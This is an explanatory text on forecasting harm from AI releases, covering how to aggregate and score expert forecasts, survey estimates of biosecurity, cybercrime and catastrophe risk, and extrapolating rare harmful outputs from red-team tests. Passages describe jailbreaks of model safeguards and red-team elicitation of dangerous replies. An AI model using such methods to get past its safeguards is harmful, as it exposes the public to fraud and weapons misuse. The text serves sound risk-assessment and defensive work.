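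To take the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is 0.0081, or a probability of 0.8 percent. This method compares forecasts by ratio, so going from 0.1 to 1 percent counts about as much as going from 1 to 10 percent. That suits rare events, where people's forecasts often differ by factors of ten. Another advantage is that if a new finding leads all five panellists to double their odds, the group's odds double too.

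The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts. If the panellist who said 0.1 percent had said 0.001 percent instead, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.3 percent. A single forecast of zero would make the combined forecast zero, so organisers who use the geometric mean have to set a minimum above zero.

None of the three rules is correct for every panel. The company has to choose one before it sees the forecasts, because afterwards it could pick whichever rule permits the launch it wants. It should also report the spread of the forecasts. This panel has the same median as one on which everyone says 0.5 percent, but here the company has a reason to talk to the person who said 10 percent.

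LEAP separates experts' uncertainty about their own answers from disagreement between them. On the question about work hours, uncertainty accounted for 53 percent of the total variation and disagreement for 47 percent. A company might reduce disagreement by sharing evidence within the panel, but if the experts are all unsure, they probably need new evidence.

Conditional forecasts need one more precaution, which is to calculate each panellist's estimate of the effect before taking the median. Suppose three panellists put the risk at 1, 4 and 6 percent with the filter, and at 9, 5 and 10 percent without it. The medians are 4 and 9 percent, which suggests that the filter lowers the risk by five percentage points. But the panellists' own estimates of the reduction are eight, one and four points, with a median of four. The second calculation is closer to what the launch manager asked.

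### What the record must contain

Once the panellists have made their last revisions, the organiser locks the record. LEAP lets respondents edit their answers for a short time after each survey opens and analyses only the final version. A record for the filter question might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and rules | The full text for both conditions, with the sources, the dates and the $1 million minimum |
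| Time of locking | 3 March 2027, 14:00 |
| Model and safeguards | Third release candidate with version 1.2 of the filter; the red team tested the second candidate |
| Briefing | The red-team report (41 of 50 letters) and the FBI's figures for 2025 |
| Estimates | Each panellist's first and final probabilities under both conditions, with reasons, under a code name |
| Aggregation | Median of final answers, chosen before the first round |
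| Resolver | A named retired judge and a named deputy, for a fee that doesn't depend on the answer |
| Decision | Launched with the filter on 20 March 2027; the reasons; any later change to the filter |

The record has to specify the model version, a detail that is easy to overlook. If the company improves the model after the panel has answered, the forecast is about a version that was never released. The record also has to include the release decision, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition came true. If the company launches with the filter and switches it off for business customers three weeks later, neither the "with filter" nor the "without filter" condition fully holds, and the resolver needs to know that.

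A forecaster's reasons help most when the forecast goes wrong. A panellist may have said 4 percent because she expected banks to catch most of the scams. If the banks did catch them but the scammers switched to gift cards, the company has learned something it can use. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares forecasts from AI systems and people, the superforecasters also recorded their search terms and the web pages they found useful.

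The rules should also specify what happens if a source changes. ForecastBench scores some questions against the latest available data, so a score can change when a statistical office revises its figures. The FBI question in the tax-letter case uses the first published edition. Either approach works if the record specifies which one applies. Sources can also disappear, as when OpenAI dropped a risk category from its safety framework and forecasters lost a question that depended on it.

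### Confidential forecasts

A company may have good reasons not to publish such a record at launch. The panel's reasoning might show criminals which banks are slow, or reveal what the company knows about a competitor. Panellists may also be franker if they don't expect their doubts to be published immediately.

As in OpenAI's case, the company could still publish the panel's size and the aggregation rule immediately. It could set a date for releasing the rest, with dangerous details removed.

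If the company publishes the forecast record some time after locking it, readers have to trust that nobody edited it in the meantime. To let them check, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day it locks it. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file, and changing a single comma in the file would produce a different string. When the company publishes the file, anyone can run the same program and check that the result matches the original hash. If the company removes details from the published version, an outside auditor who sees the full file can make the comparison instead.

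A hash doesn't prevent selective publication. A company that has hashed 40 forecasts could reveal the ten that turned out well and withhold the rest. To prevent that, it could number the forecasts and announce the total, or leave copies with an outside body that will publish all of them on the agreed date.

### How wording decided a question about government restrictions

A question in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 soon showed how much depends on wording. It asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June.

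Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, and that treating access to a model as an export was new.

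Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could do the same things.

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order didn't count, although many people would say that a government had restricted an AI model on safety grounds. It didn't count because the question was about a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released these models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* dates the public release of Fable 5 to 9 June, three days before the order. If the order had arrived on 8 June, the answer might well have been yes.

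The institute was right to apply its own wording. Forecasters had answered the question as written, and some of those who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a model rather than its release. Stretching the rules would have penalised them for reading carefully. But a minister who hears that experts see "a 50 percent chance of government restrictions by 2030" would probably think that the order of 12 June counted.

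Other parts of the question's wording could also have caused disputes. The wording was "safety grounds", but the government cited national security. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, only to trusted organisations, so one could argue that its initial public release had not yet happened.

An even harder case came on 26 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI held back the full public launch of its new model at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. This time the government acted before the public release, but its action was a request, and OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks. The institute said it would monitor news about GPT-5.6 to see whether government action met the criteria.

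The question writer could have avoided much of this by asking separate questions about orders before a release, orders after it, and requests that a company accepts. Each question would also need to state a minimum duration. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a delay of that length should count.

### Scoring rules

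For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the most common measure is the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A person who gave an 80 percent chance of a government restriction by the end of 2026 would score 0.04 if the June order counted and 0.64 if nothing that year counted.

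The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f. Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= f² − 2pf + p
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the second term, which depends only on her belief. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when f = p. So any answer other than her true belief makes her expected score worse.

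The logarithmic score is also proper. It is ln(f) if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. It differs most from the Brier score on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score therefore suits a panel on catastrophes better. However, a forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the event happens, so one careless panellist can ruin an average score.

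For quantities such as the dollar value of fraud losses, LEAP asks forecasters for values at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It penalises a 25th-percentile forecast three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount, because the true value should be above that forecast three times out of four.

Prizes can undo these incentives. Murphy and colleagues warn that when only top performers win large prizes, forecasters may do better by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. Someone in the middle of the ranking has little to lose from an extreme forecast. Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids this.

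### Why rare disasters are hard to score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but this can take a very long time to show in the scores. For example, if the annual risk of a certain disaster is 1.5 percent, a panel that correctly forecasts 1.5 percent could score worse for many years than a panel that forecasts 0.3 percent.

In a year without the disaster, the second panel looks slightly better. It gave that outcome 99.7 percent and its rival gave it 98.5, so the evidence shifts in its favour by a factor of about 1.012. In a year with the disaster, the evidence shifts towards the first panel by a factor of five. The first panel's expected gain in logarithmic score per year is

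0.015 × ln(0.015/0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) = 0.0241 − 0.0119 = 0.0122

Suppose the company wants evidence of 20 to 1 before it trusts one panel over the other. On the logarithmic scale that is ln(20), or about 3.00, and dividing it by 0.0122 gives about 245 years. By then the disaster would have happened three or four times, on average.

Ten quiet years would hardly help show which panel is right. Even if the annual risk is 1.5 percent, there is an 86 percent chance of ten quiet years, and they would shift the odds by only 13 percent, towards the panel that is wrong. The calculation assumes that years are independent and that the risk stays the same, which is generous when companies release new models every few months.

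A company that launches next month can't use this kind of record to choose its panel.

### Partial remedies

Organisers can ask about events that would happen sooner. Instead of asking about the billion-dollar fraud, they might ask whether criminals will advertise a working jailbreak for the model within three months, or whether a bank will report a scam that used it. These questions resolve quickly, and the answers may be useful in themselves.

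Forecasts of a warning sign, such as jailbreaks, can be scored, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how likely it is to follow the sign, and that estimate remains unscored. A forecaster may be excellent at predicting jailbreaks and badly wrong about how many of them lead to large losses. The disaster could also happen without the expected sign.

Another approach is to score the same people on many related questions. With 50 independent questions a year, each with the risks in the example above, the 245 years would fall to about five. But questions about AI are rarely that independent. If 50 questions all concern the same model, one unexpected flaw could determine the answers to most of them.

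Forecasters can be scored sooner on more common events. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the project that first identified superforecasters needed nine months. ForecastBench shortens the wait by provisionally scoring forecasts on unresolved questions from forecasting platforms against the previous day's crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd until the question resolves.

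*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will answer, and are scored on that prediction. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. The method works for outcomes a century away. It also works for forecasts about a launch that a company decided against, which ordinary scoring can't assess because there is no outcome to compare them with.

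Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but such a test can't show that the method works on questions that will never have an answer.

The main danger of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared errors. If skilled forecasters all underestimate a new kind of fraud, each of them still scores well. It also discourages people from using what only they know. A fraud investigator who has seen an unreported weakness in the banking system may believe the risk is 10 percent and expect the others to say 0.5 percent. She expects to score best by answering 0.5 percent, so the company doesn't learn about the weakness. An organiser could ask for both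 numbers, but could immediately score only her prediction of the others' forecasts.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that even modest gains, limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, would save many lives in expectation.

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". Their average answer was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

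An expert's best answer can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that 90 percent of the panel will say "rapid", and an 80 percent chance that 5 percent will. Under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses for single-number estimates, her best answer is the average, 22 percent. Under a rule based on the absolute size of the error, it would be 5 percent. Her belief about AI is the same in both cases, so readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret her number.

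## What expert panels estimate about harm

Several panels have published probabilities of harm from AI. Of three of the largest surveys, from 2025 and 2026, one covers epidemics, another covers AI disasters and cybercrime, and the third covers 24 kinds of risk.

### The risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study of July 2025 is probably the most relevant to a developer, because it links the risk of harm to test results a company could get from its own model. The researchers asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks.

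The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The panel then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability. In one, an evaluation in early 2026 showed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses. That assumption raised the median to 1.5 percent. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. An increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and probably far more, since some epidemics would kill millions.

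The researchers also asked how safeguards would change the risk. When experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed two sets of measures. In the first, AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can remove its safeguards.) In the second, major economies require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, the measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90 percent. This calculation subtracts medians, so it only approximates the reduction that a typical expert expected.

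It would seem more alarming if half of non-experts could make influenza than if a model scored high on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate was a quarter of a percentage point lower for the influenza scenario. With 46 experts, that difference may be noise. The experts may also have thought that a model with a top virologist's knowledge could help skilled attackers with viruses more dangerous than influenza.

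A developer whose model passes the virology test can't conclude that the risk is now 1.5 percent. Most panellists didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so they were imagining a world where AI had advanced much faster than they expected. Their forecast for 2028 would include everything else they inferred about that world, such as how good other models would be.

The condition had already been met, since OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But after this result was public, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 other forecasters and specialists, and the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. This was despite the survey also counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion without killing 100,000 people. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different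 members. Still, the second panel evidently didn't think the test result had raised the risk to anything like 1.5 percent. Perhaps its members thought the test covers only a small part of what an attacker needs, or some of them hadn't heard about the result.

Respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range that runs from about one such outbreak in 20,000 years to about one a century. The confidence intervals in the institute's charts for the earlier study show how precisely the researchers estimated the medians, not how far the experts disagreed. Jackson and colleagues warn that such differences between groups of experts leave even the human baseline uncertain.

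Evidence can bring these views somewhat closer together. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, after learning that language models had given novices no significant advantage in the Active Site trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range narrowed notably. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing could be due to conformity.

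### AI disasters under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

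The question's two thresholds differ greatly in severity. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people, whereas $100 billion is nearly five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for 2025. A "yes" therefore does not necessarily mean anything close to a global disaster.

The 62 percent also covers very different possible causes. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The developer of a chat model may be able to make a cyberattack less likely, but has little influence over an autopilot or a military drone.

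For several other questions, the institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the table, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
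|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

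The institute summarises the first three rows as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

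The institute says that the gap between the columns only partially identifies the harm that faster AI progress would cause. The cybercrime forecasts for 2026 show why. The scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, yet the median expert expected $6 billion more in losses in 2026 under rapid progress, although the year was almost half over. Presumably the experts reasoned that if AI will be that advanced by 2030, it must already be progressing faster than it seems. That is a sensible way to predict losses, but a company that slowed its own research wouldn't prevent $6 billion of them.

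For the company in the tax-letter case, the cybercrime rows are the most useful part of the survey because the FBI publishes a new total every year. Losses roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing about 27 percent a year. The experts' median for 2031 implies slower growth, about 14 percent a year under slow progress and 22 percent under rapid progress, in which AI matches the best humans at most tasks. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $86 billion in 2031, not far below the $93 billion that experts gave only a one-in-four chance of reaching under rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as better defences, but a panellist who uses their median as a baseline should know that it includes that slowdown.

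### Twenty-four risks in three rounds

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare many risks on a common scale. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries through invitations, referrals from colleagues and a public self-nomination form. The experts answered three rounds of questions in September, October and November 2025, with anonymous feedback between rounds, and 214 of them (79 percent) completed all three.

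Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something less tangible on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

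| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| Power centralization | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 17 percent | 7 percent |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | about 17 percent | 9 percent |

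Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five remained above 10 percent: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 percent.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The median forecasts of LEAP's experts imply about a 16 percent chance that AI of any kind will kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period, even though its threshold for catastrophic harm was far higher than 50 deaths.

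Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the Delphi scale also counted harms to rights, privacy and democracy. Another part may come from Saeri and colleagues' use of means, which give more influence to a worried minority than LEAP's medians do. The response format may matter too. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, and 20 percent is close to the panel's estimate for the most severe risks.

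The choice of experts probably also raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, particularly in their own specialities. The panellists also had no record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research has found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues present the estimates as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining them across risks. Eighteen independent risks with a 10 percent chance each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the risks in the survey overlap and are probably correlated.

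Over the three rounds, the panel agreed much more about who is exposed to the risks than about how bad the harm would be. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent of ratings met this standard, compared with 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable". Experts generally saw AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other rule-makers.

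Each expert gave a probability distribution for severity, so Saeri and colleagues didn't apply a consensus test to it. The experts' expected level of harm clustered around "substantial", which covers up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses. But they disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe, which is the most important estimate for a dangerous launch.

A developer could use this study to check its list of tests. If its red team has spent months on toxic content and a week on cyberattacks, the ranking is a reason to question that split. The study is much less useful for choosing a safeguard. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21 to 12 percent therefore can't be used to estimate what a better jailbreak filter would achieve.

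### Why the surveys are more useful to a government than for a single launch

In all three surveys, panellists considered AI in general. A company deciding whether to launch a model needs to know how much the launch would change the risk, which depends on the model, the terms of access and what rivals are doing.

Suppose a company has a model that can match the top virologists and accepts the biosecurity panel's estimate of an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk. If it would be the first to release such a model, and a rival will release an equal one six months later regardless, waiting those six months would avoid about 0.6 percentage points of risk. If two rivals already sell such models, waiting would avoid almost none. The panel's estimate is the same in both cases because the panellists weren't told anything about rivals.

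The terms of access could make an even larger difference. A model would get the same score on the virology test whether the company offered it to 50 vetted laboratories or let anyone download the weights. But someone could use downloaded weights for years, even if the company regretted the release after a week.

The 0.4 percent estimate for safeguards has a similar limitation. It applies only if AI companies in general protect their models and the law requires DNA sellers to screen orders, and no single company can ensure either. If one company protects its own model, an attacker may still use a less careful competitor's, and the company can only lobby for a screening law.

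A legislator can make better use of these estimates because she can set rules for every company at once. If she is considering mandatory safeguards together with mandatory DNA screening, the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is close to the estimate she needs. She would need separate forecasts for the effect of the screening law alone.

Companies can still use the surveys earlier, when deciding which test results should trigger stronger protections. They could also brief their own panels with the estimates, which the panelists would then adjust for the actual model, its price and access checks, and the alternatives already on the market.

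### The objection to extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't use the most extreme of these forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement.

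Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by perhaps 20 percent depending on whom they count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction from AI has no such comparison group. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

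A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although this has never happened, because an impact is a purely physical event. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Expert panels therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which can't be validated for such a rare event by checking how accurate their past forecasts were.

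Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially when the burden falls mainly on some of them. For example, people who would benefit from an open AI model could reasonably refuse to accept a ban on open releases based on a risk estimate that nobody can justify to them.

When the two reposted the essay more than two years later, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. But they think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. In the original essay, they also accepted that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore applies to a government that cites such a forecast to block a release, but not to a developer that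 uses it in its own release decision. This is a little surprising, since a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to the essay in defense of forecasting. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus but was not writing officially on its behalf. She read the essay as opposing the use of forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in policy unless the system is purely physical, and she argued that such forecasts are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a narrower claim in the repost, where they limit the problem to existential risk from AI. The forum's automatic summary of her reply lists accountability among her reasons, since others can track who consistently predicts AI progress well if people state probabilities. This is true, but a good record on AI progress doesn't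 show that someone can estimate the chance of extinction.

Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, made the stronger point that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make the risk worse. Englander agreed, though, that governments should look for policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Compulsory screening of DNA orders may be one, because it would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

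None of the three surveys has a separate question about extinction, but the objection applies most clearly to LEAP's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Plagues and wars have killed on a vast scale, but forecasters can learn little from them about the chance that AI will. The objection also applies to parts of the Delphi study, whose highest level of physical harm includes both a million deaths and threats to humanity's existence. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that the lack of historical rates makes it especially hard to calibrate estimates for dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI with conflicting goals.

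The objection applies less to the biosecurity study, because past epidemics and laboratory accidents provide some basis for the 0.3 percent estimate, though not for how much AI would add to the risk. It doesn't apply to LEAP's cybercrime forecasts, because anyone can check whether $25 billion or $31 billion was closer once the FBI publishes its total for 2026.

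## Calculating deployment risk from test results

The surveys asked about AI in general, but a company preparing a launch has test results for its own model. Researchers have tried to use such results to calculate what will happen after the release. One method uses a few hundred test prompts to estimate how bad the worst failures will be among many thousands of prompts. Another combines test scores with expert estimates to calculate the harm in dollars.

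### Extrapolating from a small test

Suppose the company in the tax-letter case adds its filter, and the red team then sends 1,000 prompts without getting a usable letter. Kaur's calculation, which counts each reply as a pass or a fail, can only put an upper limit on the average failure rate. But a model's output is partly random, so refused prompts can differ in how likely they are to work if sent again. One might work on the 200th try, while another might not work in a million.

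In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the tester can calculate the probability in a single pass, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word.

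Much of the risk after launch comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(100) is about the tenth-highest value and Q(1,000) is about the highest. The company wants to know Q(100,000), but its test is too small to measure it.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the type called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

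ψ = −ln(−ln p)

With a Gumbel-type tail, the share S of prompts that score above ψ shrinks exponentially as ψ rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n reaches, and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

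Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

It follows that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose that one of the company's prompts in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. (The numbers are invented, and a real fit would use ten points, not two.)

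| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The red team saw no failures, but among 100,000 similar prompts, the company should expect one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. A fraudster who found that prompt could use it repeatedly.

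The same fitted line also gives the chance of at least one failure when users send each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Deployment risk can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce harmful output. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent one-in-50,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 86 percent.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

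Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used a small subset of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger subset. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close.

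The average error across those sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were minor in absolute terms, but they would still matter to a company with a billion users.

The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An overestimate might lead a company to delay a release unnecessarily, but that is usually better than an underestimate that falsely reassures it.

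Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and searched them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Like Kaur's calculation, this method assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. In the experiments, both came from the same pool, but after a launch, attackers adapt to the model's defences and customers find uses that nobody tested. If every test prompt asks for a letter in English and fraudsters discover that the filter misses letters in Welsh, the fitted line won't predict how often they succeed. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, and continuing to measure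 elicitation probabilities after launch.

The method is also untested at the scale of popular models, which answer billions of queries a day. The largest extrapolation in the experiments covered a factor of 1,000, though Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to that scale. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would cover only capability, which is one of the steps between a test result and harm.

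### From a benchmark score to annual losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate the rest of the chain. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. As their companion paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, researchers often develop scenarios and numbers separately. The method joins them in six steps:

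1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The classifications they use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so modellers have to pick a few.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident reports and statistics, and have an expert review them.
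4. Choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for each quantity, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

To see whether the review in step 3 would catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though they tested only one person.

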